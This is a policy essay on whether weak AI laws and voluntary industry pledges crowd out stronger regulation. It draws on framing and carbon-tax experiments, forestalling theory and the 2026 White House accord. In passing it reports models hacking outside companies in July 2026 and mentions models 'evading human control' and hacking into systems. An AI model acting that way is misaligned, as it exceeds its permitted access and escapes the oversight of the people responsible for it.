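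Easy measures had little to crowd out in this window. The best candidate for a measure that did so is the electricity bill, which the House passed on 16 September. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) described the vote as going ahead while AI regulation stalled. The bill would require state regulators to *consider* a standard under which utilities charge data centres the full cost of new power, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless". Members of both parties were saying that no AI safety bill would move, for reasons unrelated to electricity, so the chance of a strong safety law that month was close to zero with or without the vote.

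The White House accord is harder to judge. On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles after meeting technology executives. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he offered no legislation. The accord gave opponents of regulation something to cite, but they had opposed regulation before the accord existed. Cruz gave other reasons for objecting to Warner's bill, including the power it would give the Commerce Department.

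### Framing and the fear of distraction

How people think about a measure depends partly on framing, which means presenting a matter so that one consideration stands out. In a 1997 study, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two local news reports about the same Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report treated the rally as a question of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies.

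The main argument about framing in AI policy concerns extinction. Critics say that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The critics' claim is that one set of problems crowds out another, and it is one of the few crowding-out claims in AI policy that anyone has tested directly.

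Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. The control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

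Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the second increase could be chance once the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they tested. If worry were a fixed quantity, these ratings should have fallen. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

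The one contrary result came from the second study, where headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, this fell just short of statistical significance. The larger third study found a small, insignificant rise instead. The distraction effect on individuals is therefore probably small or absent, though the results aren't fully consistent.

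The experiments can't show what happens in Congress, because participants can rate every danger highly, while committees have to choose which bills to hear first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, similarly says that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

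*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, goes through the steps needed for the institutional version of the argument that talk of existential risk draws effort away from present harms. One step is that this talk increased investment and hype. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did bring in money, someone would still have to show that the money drew effort away from present harms.

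In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that nearby harms, such as job losses and damage to mental health, raise concern more than extinction does. Several of them worked for advocacy groups, which have a practical interest in which messages work. Ten months later, though, the message that spread furthest was Coxon's warning about extinction, a post with 70 million views. Their result may still hold for most messages at most times, since that warning followed months of alarming news. They were also asking about sustained mobilisation, which a widely viewed post does not guarantee.

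### When extreme demands help moderate ones

Some advocates hope that calls for a ban will make licensing look like a reasonable compromise. Researchers call the effect of a movement's extreme wing on its moderates a radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt the moderates.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement, in two online experiments with 2,772 people published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group, campaigning against animal cruelty in one study and climate change in the other, and a second group whose demands and tactics were more or less radical. Support for the moderate group rose when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. Radical demands alone did not produce the effect.

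Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar in a study of real protests. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. The study did not randomly assign people to hear about the protest, so other differences between them might explain part of the link. In a 2020 paper, however, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movements that used them.

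This evidence is weaker support in the case of AI than advocates might like. The effect in the experiments came from tactics rather than demands, and Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence is a radical demand that a senator made by ordinary means. The studies also measured support for organisations, and a voter might come to like a moderate campaign group without caring any more about its bill.

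### How much evidence a measure needs

Framing also affects how much proof people demand before they will consider a measure at all. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that if policymakers want "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. They proposed four milestones:

- a classification of the ways in which AI could cause harm;
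- research on marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to what exists without it;
- a classification of possible policies;
- a blueprint that matches policies to different future conditions.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. Some harms are hard to measure, and others have no precedent. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also objected that the article did not disclose the commercial ties of five of its 17 authors. Such ties are a reason for caution, but they don't refute an argument.

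Their main proposal depends on the difference between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process regulation limits how they go about it, like a required nutrition label. They argue that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules *sooner*, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Most of the 15 goals they list are consensus measures, such as incident reporting, though the list also includes mandatory outside risk assessments. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one, a public AI institute.

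Bommasani's later work addresses much of this objection. The California report of 2025 accepts forecasts and reasoning as evidence, alongside harms that have already occurred. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that one would do enormous damage. A 2025 article in *Science* by Bommasani and many of the original co-authors argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, for instance by protecting outside researchers who test models. The two sides now largely agree on process rules, but still disagree about how much proof should be needed to justify licensing or a power to block models.

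Casper and colleagues don't consider that a process law might prevent a substantive one from passing. They answer the opposite complaint, that process rules might lead to stricter ones, by arguing that this would happen because the information had persuaded people. They call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" because they count only unnecessary paperwork. If process rules crowd out stronger ones, that loss should count as a downside too.

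The events of 2026 also suggest that evidence alone may not be enough to produce a law. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 partly on the ground that AI policy should rest on empirical evidence. In July 2026 models hacked outside companies, which led to new bills, but Congress had passed no safety law in response by the end of September. Bommasani's fourth milestone, a plan that legislators agree in advance to follow under given conditions, therefore looks more valuable, because it would leave less to negotiate while a policy window is open.

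### Common ground between the two camps

If concern about present harms doesn't compete with concern about catastrophe in people's minds, advocates of each could work together. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, urged them to do so, arguing that their feud left technology lobbyists with less opposition. They suggested measures that both camps could support for their own reasons: more expertise in government, better methods for measuring what AI systems can do, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure rules, and clear liability.

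An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), argues that harms from existing AI systems, including political and social ones, could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. If so, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to address some of today's problems, which gives the two camps a further reason to cooperate.

Agreement among advocates is different from agreement with industry. Arnold and Toner's list includes audits and liability, which developers have fought, and they expected serious opposition even to incident tracking. Their strategy is closer to Schattschneider's advice that the losing side bring more people into the fight. They don't test whether the feud kept advocates from winning any laws, and Congress might also have resisted advocates who were united.

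A coalition of this sort is also limited by its least willing member if the two camps support only what both want. They will then drop limits on computing power, which do little about biased hiring software, and probably rules on hiring software too. They can avoid this by trading, with each camp backing a measure that matters mainly to the other, and neither has to adopt the other's fears to do so. In September 2026, the speakers for one AI conference in Washington included both Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon, who agree on very little else.

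## Whether a small measure reduces demand for a larger one

A weak AI law might reduce public demand for a stronger one, even if it takes little of a legislature's time. A voter who hears that frontier developers must now publish safety frameworks may conclude that someone is dealing with the problem and ask for nothing more. Researchers have tested this reassurance effect mainly on climate policy, in experiments where some participants consider a modest measure before judging a demanding one.

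The same news could have the opposite effect. A voter who had never thought about AI risk may reason that legislators wouldn't require plans for catastrophes unless catastrophes were possible. Social scientists use the term "spillover" for the effect of one action or policy on support for another. Spillover is negative when the first policy reassures people and positive when it alarms them. Both can occur in the same person, and a survey then measures only the net effect.

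### When it is reasonable to want less

A fall in support can be justified. Suppose an industry causes harm worth 100 a year, and a strict law would prevent 80 of it at a cost of 50, for a net benefit of 30. If a voluntary scheme already prevents 40, the law would prevent only 40 more but still cost 50, so people have good reason to oppose it.

If the scheme prevents only 10, the law prevents another 70 and is still worth its cost. Someone who opposes the law because they think the scheme prevents 40 has a false sense of security. An experiment that measures only support for the law can't distinguish this person from one who has judged the scheme correctly.

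### A carbon tax and a green default

The best-known evidence for reassurance comes from *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein. The demanding measure was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon, and the modest one was a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding any of them. The nudge would require electricity companies to enrol households in a renewable-energy plan by default, but any household could opt out.

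In the first experiment, 201 Americans imagined that they were policymakers. Half of them could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% adopted it. The other half could adopt the tax, the green default, both or neither, and 55% adopted the tax. Nobody had to give up the tax to get the default, so a simple preference for the default can't explain the difference. The sample was small, so the true drop could have been anywhere from 2 to 29 percentage points.

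The later experiments repeated the test with different descriptions, orders and participants. In some of them, people decided on one policy before hearing about the other.

| Experiment | People in the comparison | Support for the carbon tax alone, or when it came first | Support when a default was also on offer, or came first | Could the drop be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% | Unlikely |
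| 1B, tax described mildly | 401 | 72% | 63% | Yes |
| 1B, costs to households stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% | Yes |
| 2, green default | 402 | 45% | 26% | Very unlikely |
| 2, retirement-savings default | 400 | 44% | 44% | No drop |
| 3A, default first | 409 | 61% | 43% | Very unlikely |
| 3B, policy-school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% | Very unlikely |
| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% | Yes |

In the weakest replications, support fell by eight or nine points, and each of these drops could be chance on its own. But support fell every time the default concerned climate, and when Hagmann and colleagues combined the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations (margin of error 0.22 to 0.37). The effect is therefore probably real for this pair of policies, although the first experiment's 15-point drop may not be typical.

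The retirement default in the second experiment tested a simpler explanation, that people dislike adopting two policies at once. If they did, this default for pension plans should also have reduced support for the carbon tax, but it had no effect. The order of the questions also mattered in only one direction, since people who considered the tax first were as willing to adopt the green default as anyone else, at about 86%.

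A similar effect appeared in pensions policy. Support for expanding Social Security, the American public pension, fell from 59% to 41% when people considered a savings default first.

The alumni came from Carnegie Mellon University's school of public policy, and just over half of them had influenced policy in their work. Even in this experienced group, support fell from 73% to 55% for the carbon tax and from 68% to 49% for expanding Social Security, though only about one in seven of the alumni contacted completed the survey.

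### Telling people how little the small measure does

The fourth experiment tested ways to remove the effect. One group considered the green default first, but also learned that defaults affect only a fraction of households and that home electricity accounts for a small share of emissions. Support for the tax in this group was 72%, compared with 60% among people who considered the default first without that information. Another group learned that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes, and 73% supported it. Neither message significantly changed support for the default.

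This is encouraging for anyone who wants both measures, but no group received the information without first considering the default. Learning that home electricity matters little might make people want a carbon tax whether or not a default had reassured them, so the information may have offset the default's effect without removing the reassurance that caused it.

Why support fell is uncertain. Participants generally rated the default as at least as effective as the tax, which greatly overrates the default, but support also fell among people who knew the tax would do more. Hagmann and colleagues suspect that people who dislike a policy's cost wishfully persuade themselves that a cheap alternative will be enough. If that were the whole explanation, stressing the tax's cost should have made the drop larger, but support fell by about eight points whether or not the description stressed cost.

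The sponsor of an AI disclosure law could say openly that the law will not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. In the carbon-tax experiment, being open about the modest measure's limits barely reduced support for it. A sponsor who calls the law a solution to AI risk is more likely to reduce support for later measures.

### When companies act first

A green default is a government policy, but *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) examined voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies restrain themselves and the government does nothing. Its participants were voters, activists and government officials, the three groups whose demands might lead to regulation. The activists were affiliates of the National Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group.

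Such programmes vary in breadth (how many companies in an industry take part) and depth (how much the companies promise to do). Even fairly shallow programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, perhaps because companies that stay out provide an obvious reason to regulate.

The results for activists and officials matter more for crowding out than those for voters, because activists keep pressing an issue between elections and officials help decide what the government proposes. A modest promise from a whole industry weakened the environmental activists' demands, even though such committed people might seem especially hard to reassure.

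Many consensus AI laws are also broad and shallow, because they bind every company above a threshold but may require little of each. If people respond to a weak law as they did to these programmes, the universal coverage that makes the law fair could also reassure them. The comparison is uncertain, however, because a voluntary programme suggests that government isn't needed, while a law at least establishes that government has a role.

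Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found evidence for the rival claim. Announcements that companies had changed a disputed practice, such as by switching to cage-free eggs or sustainable forestry, could increase support for legislation on the subject, though the effect depended on people's political views. One explanation they considered is that a company's decision prompts people to recognise a problem that needs regulation.

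The two papers may conflict less than they appear to. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies were already starting to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that would go further than the voluntary programme. A corporate promise could lead people both to want it made compulsory and to lose interest in anything stricter. In AI policy, a company's decision to publish a safety framework might therefore raise support for a law that requires frameworks but lower it for a licensing bill.

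### Personal habits and political demands

Much more research concerns people's own behaviour, such as whether someone who recycles feels entitled to stop caring about climate policy. Psychologists call it moral licensing when a good deed seems to excuse a later lapse. A related idea, single-action bias, is that people who have taken one step against a danger feel less need to take another.

Several experiments found that a small measure reduced support for a larger one. Seth Werfel reported in 2017 that Japanese participants who completed a checklist of their energy-saving habits became less supportive of raising carbon taxes. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports crowding out in agriculture when researchers prompted people to think about cheap ways to cut emissions before giving their views on national policy. Stanford University's *Why common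 climate messaging often backfires* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned which lifestyle changes cut emissions most. Participants became more committed to those changes, but when the material covered only personal behaviour, they became less likely to commit to voting or demonstrating over climate change.

Other experiments found no effect or the opposite effect. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that recalling past green actions lowered support for a carbon tax at first, but the effect disappeared, and even reversed, when people reflected on how those actions fitted their values.

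Three surveys of almost 6,000 Americans, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior?*, may explain why the results vary so much. Reminding people of their past green behaviour made them feel more strongly that they had already done enough, which should reduce demand for policy. But it also strengthened their sense of being environmentalists, which should increase that demand. On balance, the reminder didn't make people less willing to take collective action. It increased support for a carbon tax on companies but didn't change support for one on individuals.

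The difference between the two taxes matters for AI because frontier developers would bear most of the direct cost of licensing. A carbon tax on individuals gives voters a personal reason to prefer a cheap alternative, but with licensing they have less to gain by persuading themselves that a safety framework is enough. Personal cost can't be the only cause of reassurance, though, because the activists in the voluntary-programme experiment were considering rules for companies.

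Alexander Maki and colleagues pooled the results of the experiments on green behaviour in a 2019 meta-analysis. Encouraging one green behaviour slightly increased people's intentions to adopt others, but the average effects on actual behaviour and on support for policies were close to zero. This could mean that the effects of reassurance and identity often cancel out, or that neither has much effect.

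### Two Australian tests

Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested crowding out in countries that earlier research had mostly left out. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated how well ten climate measures would work. Some participants rated eight lifestyle changes and two government policies. Others rated two lifestyle changes and eight policies, or five of each.

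In the second experiment, which used a stronger contrast, 624 Australians from the general population rated eight personal energy measures, rated eight government ones, or took a science quiz. The mix of measures did not significantly change people's support for government policies, or how responsible they held the government, in either experiment.

The second experiment had about 200 people in each group, enough to usually detect an effect as large as the carbon-tax average. The first had only about 100 per group and could easily have missed an effect of that size. Neither experiment could rule out a small effect.

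One possible explanation is that participants recognised how little personal measures achieve, much like the people whom Hagmann and colleagues had told about the default's weakness. The Iranians and the students did rate government policies as more effective than personal measures. But the wider Australian sample rated government policies and personal measures about equally effective, and exposure to personal measures didn't reduce that group's support for government policies either. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that Australians and Iranians may be less inclined than Americans or Japanese to see the two as competing solutions.

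Omid Ghasemi also led a much longer study, *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?*, which followed 2,778 Australians through annual surveys from 2021 to 2024. In any given year, people with greener habits were more likely to take part in collective action and more supportive of climate policies.

That link could exist even if habits had no effect on politics, because committed environmentalists do more of both. The researchers therefore separated lasting differences between people from changes in the same person over time. If recycling reassured people, someone who recycled more than usual in 2022 should have demanded less of government in 2023, and if it drew them into politics, that person should have demanded more. The researchers found little evidence of either effect. According to Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?*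 (2026), no effect built up over several years.

Support for climate policy fell slightly between 2021 and 2024, while personal habits stayed fairly stable. *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either* (Lyne, 2026) reports that Ghasemi suggested the rising cost of living as a possible reason. Someone who looked only at the totals might have blamed the decline on recycling campaigns.

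### Small requests before large ones

Older research suggests that a small step can make people more willing to take a large one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked some Californian householders to display a tiny sign in favour of safe driving. Two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" billboard on their front lawn. About 76% agreed, compared with 17% of householders who received only the billboard request. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. A common explanation is that people who agree to a small request come to see themselves as supporters of the cause.

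Later experiments found much weaker effects. In a 1983 meta-analysis, Arthur Beaman and colleagues concluded that the effect was real but small, and that nearly half the studies had found no effect or the opposite effect.

The effect also depends on people having done something themselves, so it probably applies better to legislators than to voters. A voter who reads that Congress has passed an incident-reporting law hasn't agreed to anything. A senator who voted for the law and defended it in public has taken a position, and might find it awkward to dismiss AI risk later. But the senator could also cite that vote as proof of having acted when opposing the next bill.

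### Why the experiments disagree

The findings disagree partly because the studies looked at different kinds of small step. Citizens recycle, but the government sets a carbon tax, so someone who recycles can still think the government has done nothing. A green default and a carbon tax are both policies the government could use to address emissions, so it is easier to treat one as a substitute for the other. The same is true of weak and strong AI laws. The Australian surveys are strong evidence about habits, but the smaller experiments on the carbon tax and voluntary programmes are more relevant to crowding out in AI policy.

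Timing differs too. Participants in the carbon-tax experiments judged both measures within minutes, and neither was in force, whereas a legislature may consider a licensing bill years after passing a disclosure law. By then the first law may no longer reassure voters, because they have forgotten it or an accident has shown that it was too weak. A law in force may also reassure people more than a hypothetical one, because officials keep citing it. The experiments can't settle this, since none followed the same people before and after a real law took effect. Studies of real policy sequences come closer, though they lack random assignment.

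A shift in survey answers may also be too small, or too far from the level that matters, to change a decision. A fall from 70% to 55% leaves a majority in favour, but a fall from 61% to 43% does not. Losing a majority may not matter if legislators were ignoring it, and a small loss could decide a close referendum. None of these figures measures a change in *p*, the chance that a strong law passes without the weak one, or *q*, the chance that it passes with the weak one.

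### What is known about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a weak AI rule changes support for a stronger one. The nearest evidence is a poll of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026, which AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports. It asked people to choose between pairs of policies:

- Between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation.
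- Between the same ban and mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% the standards.
- Between the standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% no regulation.

Support for the ban was thus 42 points lower when the alternative was a milder form of regulation. This gap could appear even if the milder option reassured no one. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least will pick the ban in the first question and the standards in the second, without changing their mind about anything. The carbon-tax experiment is a better test of crowding out because participants could choose both policies.

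The poll shows that many people who would accept a ban don't prefer one. If Congress passed strong standards, advocates of a ban would probably lose these voters, who would have gotten what they wanted. However, the standards in the poll were much stronger than a disclosure law. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes them as requiring guardrails to prevent models "from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". The danger is that voters will mistake a law that only requires companies to publish their plans for one that requires those guardrails.

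In other experiments, both reassuring and alarming information changed what people wanted from AI policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more supportive of stopping AI development and use altogether.

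Such information could plausibly affect demand for rules by changing how risky people think AI is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. A weak law could reduce perceived risk by giving the impression that the risk is under control, or increase it by revealing incidents. Incident reporting seems more likely than a published framework to increase perceived risk, because it repeatedly produces bad news.

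Even if reassurance had a sizeable effect, the public might still favor stricter rules. In the June poll, 65% preferred a required government review of advanced models and 22% a voluntary one. If reassurance moved 15 points from required to voluntary review, required review would still lead by 50% to 37%. Legislators had not followed the majority, partly because few people vote based on AI policy. Reassurance could therefore do more harm by making AI seem less urgent, or by calming activists and officials, than by changing which policy voters say they prefer.

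Testing this directly would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to read that their state had just passed a safety-framework law, that it had passed none, or that it had passed one that cannot stop the release of a dangerous model. They could then ask whether people support licensing and how much the issue would affect their vote. If reassurance works as it did with the carbon tax, support for licensing should be lowest among those who read only that the law had passed.

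## Voluntary commitments that hold off binding rules

A modest measure can hold off a law even when nobody overestimates what it does. Passing a law takes money, staff and political favours, and campaigners will spend them only if the law would improve enough on what companies already do. A company can therefore avoid a strict rule by voluntarily behaving somewhat better, which is called forestalling.

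### The arithmetic of forestalling

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise, which takes resources. If they do, both sides lobby over how strict the law will be. The firms can foresee this, so they may cut just enough pollution that organising isn't worthwhile for consumers.

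Suppose a law would bring benefits of 100 and cost its supporters 60 to pass. If firms voluntarily deliver benefits of 41, the law would add only 59, which is less than the cost of passing it, so the supporters give up. If complying with the law would have cost the firms 70 and the voluntary steps cost them 25, they save 45.

Whether the public loses depends on who would have paid for the campaign. If the people who benefit would have paid for it themselves, they end up with 41 instead of 40, and the firms are better off too. Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which self-regulation helps everyone in this way. The gain comes from avoiding an expensive political fight, since the protection itself falls from 100 to 41. But if a small charity would have paid the whole 60, the charity saves its money and the rest of the public gets 41 instead of 100.

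The public also loses if firms promise 41 and deliver 15. A law would then add 85, which would easily justify the campaign for it, but supporters may not learn of the shortfall for years, and their organisation may have dissolved by then.

How much firms must deliver to prevent a campaign depends on its chance of success and how far along it is. If the chance is only 80%, they need to deliver just over 25, because 80% of the remaining 75 is 60. Below 60%, nobody would campaign, so firms would have no reason to offer anything. Firms need to deliver less if they act early, before their opponents have organised. Once supporters have put in 50 of their 60, they need only 10 more, so firms would have to deliver more than 90 to stop them.

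Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad added a regulator and the threat of boycotts in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017). A regulator who thinks a firm might regulate itself has a reason to wait, which saves administrative costs but delays protection. In their model, activists gain from self-regulation where no regulator is likely to act, because firms restrain themselves to avoid or end boycotts. But where a regulator is ready to act, firms do so to escape something stricter, and activists lose. Activists might therefore welcome self-regulation in one country and resent it in another.

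Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in state-level US data on toxic chemical releases. Releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as one would expect if firms were responding to a political threat. But conservation groups can press firms in other ways, and the pattern doesn't show that any particular law failed to pass because firms cut their releases.

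### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and in 1988 the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. For more than a decade, the American programme didn't require outside certification.

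Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. In a separate paper, they found that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the company that owns the plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution.

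Responsible Care did not stop the laws that Bhopal prompted. In 1986, before the American programme began, Congress made companies disclose their toxic releases. In 1990 it ordered rules on 189 toxic air pollutants and on preventing chemical accidents.

The industry had more success after the attacks of September 2001. In July 2002, a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill on security at chemical plants. The trade association, which had just added a security code to Responsible Care, opposed the bill. It never reached a vote in the full Senate, and Congress passed a weaker law in 2006. Opponents could point to the security code as an alternative, but heavy lobbying might have stopped the bill even without the code.

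### Germany's climate declaration

The German case comes closer to an explicit exchange. In March 1995, shortly before Berlin hosted a UN climate conference, German industry associations promised to try to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by up to 20% by 2005. In return, the government put aside a planned regulation on waste heat and agreed to give voluntary action priority over an energy tax.

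A year later, industry made the 20% target firmer and agreed to independent monitoring, but it also moved the starting year from 1987 to 1990, which let it count the closure and modernisation of inefficient East German factories after reunification. By the end of the decade companies had made much of the required progress, and in 2000 they accepted a target of 28%. Much of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The target also concerned emissions per unit of output, so companies could have kept their promise even if total emissions had risen.

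The Social Democrats and Greens won the 1998 election and introduced the tax in April 1999, although manufacturers at first paid only a fifth of the standard rate on most of their energy. The declaration therefore delayed the tax by four years at most, and perhaps less, since Helmut Kohl's government was reluctant to tax industry alone and a European carbon tax had already stalled. The waste-heat regulation never took effect.

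### Online privacy in the United States

In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, found that only 14% of commercial websites in its survey told visitors anything about how they used personal data. Companies promised to do better, and industry groups created privacy seals for websites to display. In 1999 the FTC told Congress that a general privacy law wasn't yet needed, because self-regulation was making progress.

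In a new survey in 2000, 88% of sites had at least one statement about privacy. But only 20% of the sites that collected personal data had at least partly adopted all four practices the FTC considered essential: telling people what a site collected, giving them a choice, letting them see their data and keeping it secure. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law.

Congress didn't pass the privacy law the FTC had requested, and a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request in 2001. Advertising networks had meanwhile agreed on their own rules for tracking people online, though most of the original members soon left the scheme. Twenty-five years after the FTC's request, the United States still had no general federal privacy law.

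Self-regulation is clearly partly to blame for the year lost between 1999 and 2000, because the FTC gave it as the reason to wait. Its role in the next 25 years is much less certain, because a new administration took office in 2001, the September attacks shifted attention from privacy to surveillance, and technology companies became powerful lobbyists. The promises may have delayed action past the best opportunity, which came before those changes.

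### What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release and to protect model weights. The document described the promises as lasting until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

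In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score all 16 companies. The average score was a little over 50%, though OpenAI scored 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some may have had good security that they didn't describe publicly, but outsiders can't rely on that commitment without a way to check it.

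The pledges didn't prevent binding rules from following quickly. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the pledges outlasted it, mostly because nobody needed to repeal them.

The commitments that companies signed in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025 and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

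Companies only partly complied with the Seoul commitments. Twenty companies had signed them, but in March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted only 12 companies with published frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that month without the safety report that critics thought it had promised, and 60 British politicians later accused it of breaking its commitments. Companies could also rewrite their own frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

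There is little sign that the companies' Seoul commitments stopped a law. EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on the day the commitments became public.

### The accord and the blocked bill

By 2026 the federal government was again relying on voluntary steps, such as its agreements with developers to test models before release. In June Trump signed an order asking AI companies for early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final order cut the voluntary review from 90 days in an earlier version to 30, and quotes Politico's description of the change as a victory for the industry.

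The September accord followed the same approach. Trump signed it on the 29th with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to four layers of controls:

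- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

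The third layer is a real concession for companies that had resisted compulsory audits. But the published terms set no standard for the auditor to apply, don't require the results to be published and impose no penalty. They also leave out the Seoul promise to stop work on a model whose risks are too high. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

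Earlier the same day, Senator Mark Warner had asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Ted Cruz objected. The bill covered some of the same ground as the accord but gave the government much more control:

| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary; "morally binding", in Trump's words | Enforceable |
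| Who sets the standards | The companies, at regular meetings | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Who sees a model before release | The company, and an auditor if the company arranges it | The board, at least 45 days ahead |
| Where reports of problems go | The company's own directors | The government, within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

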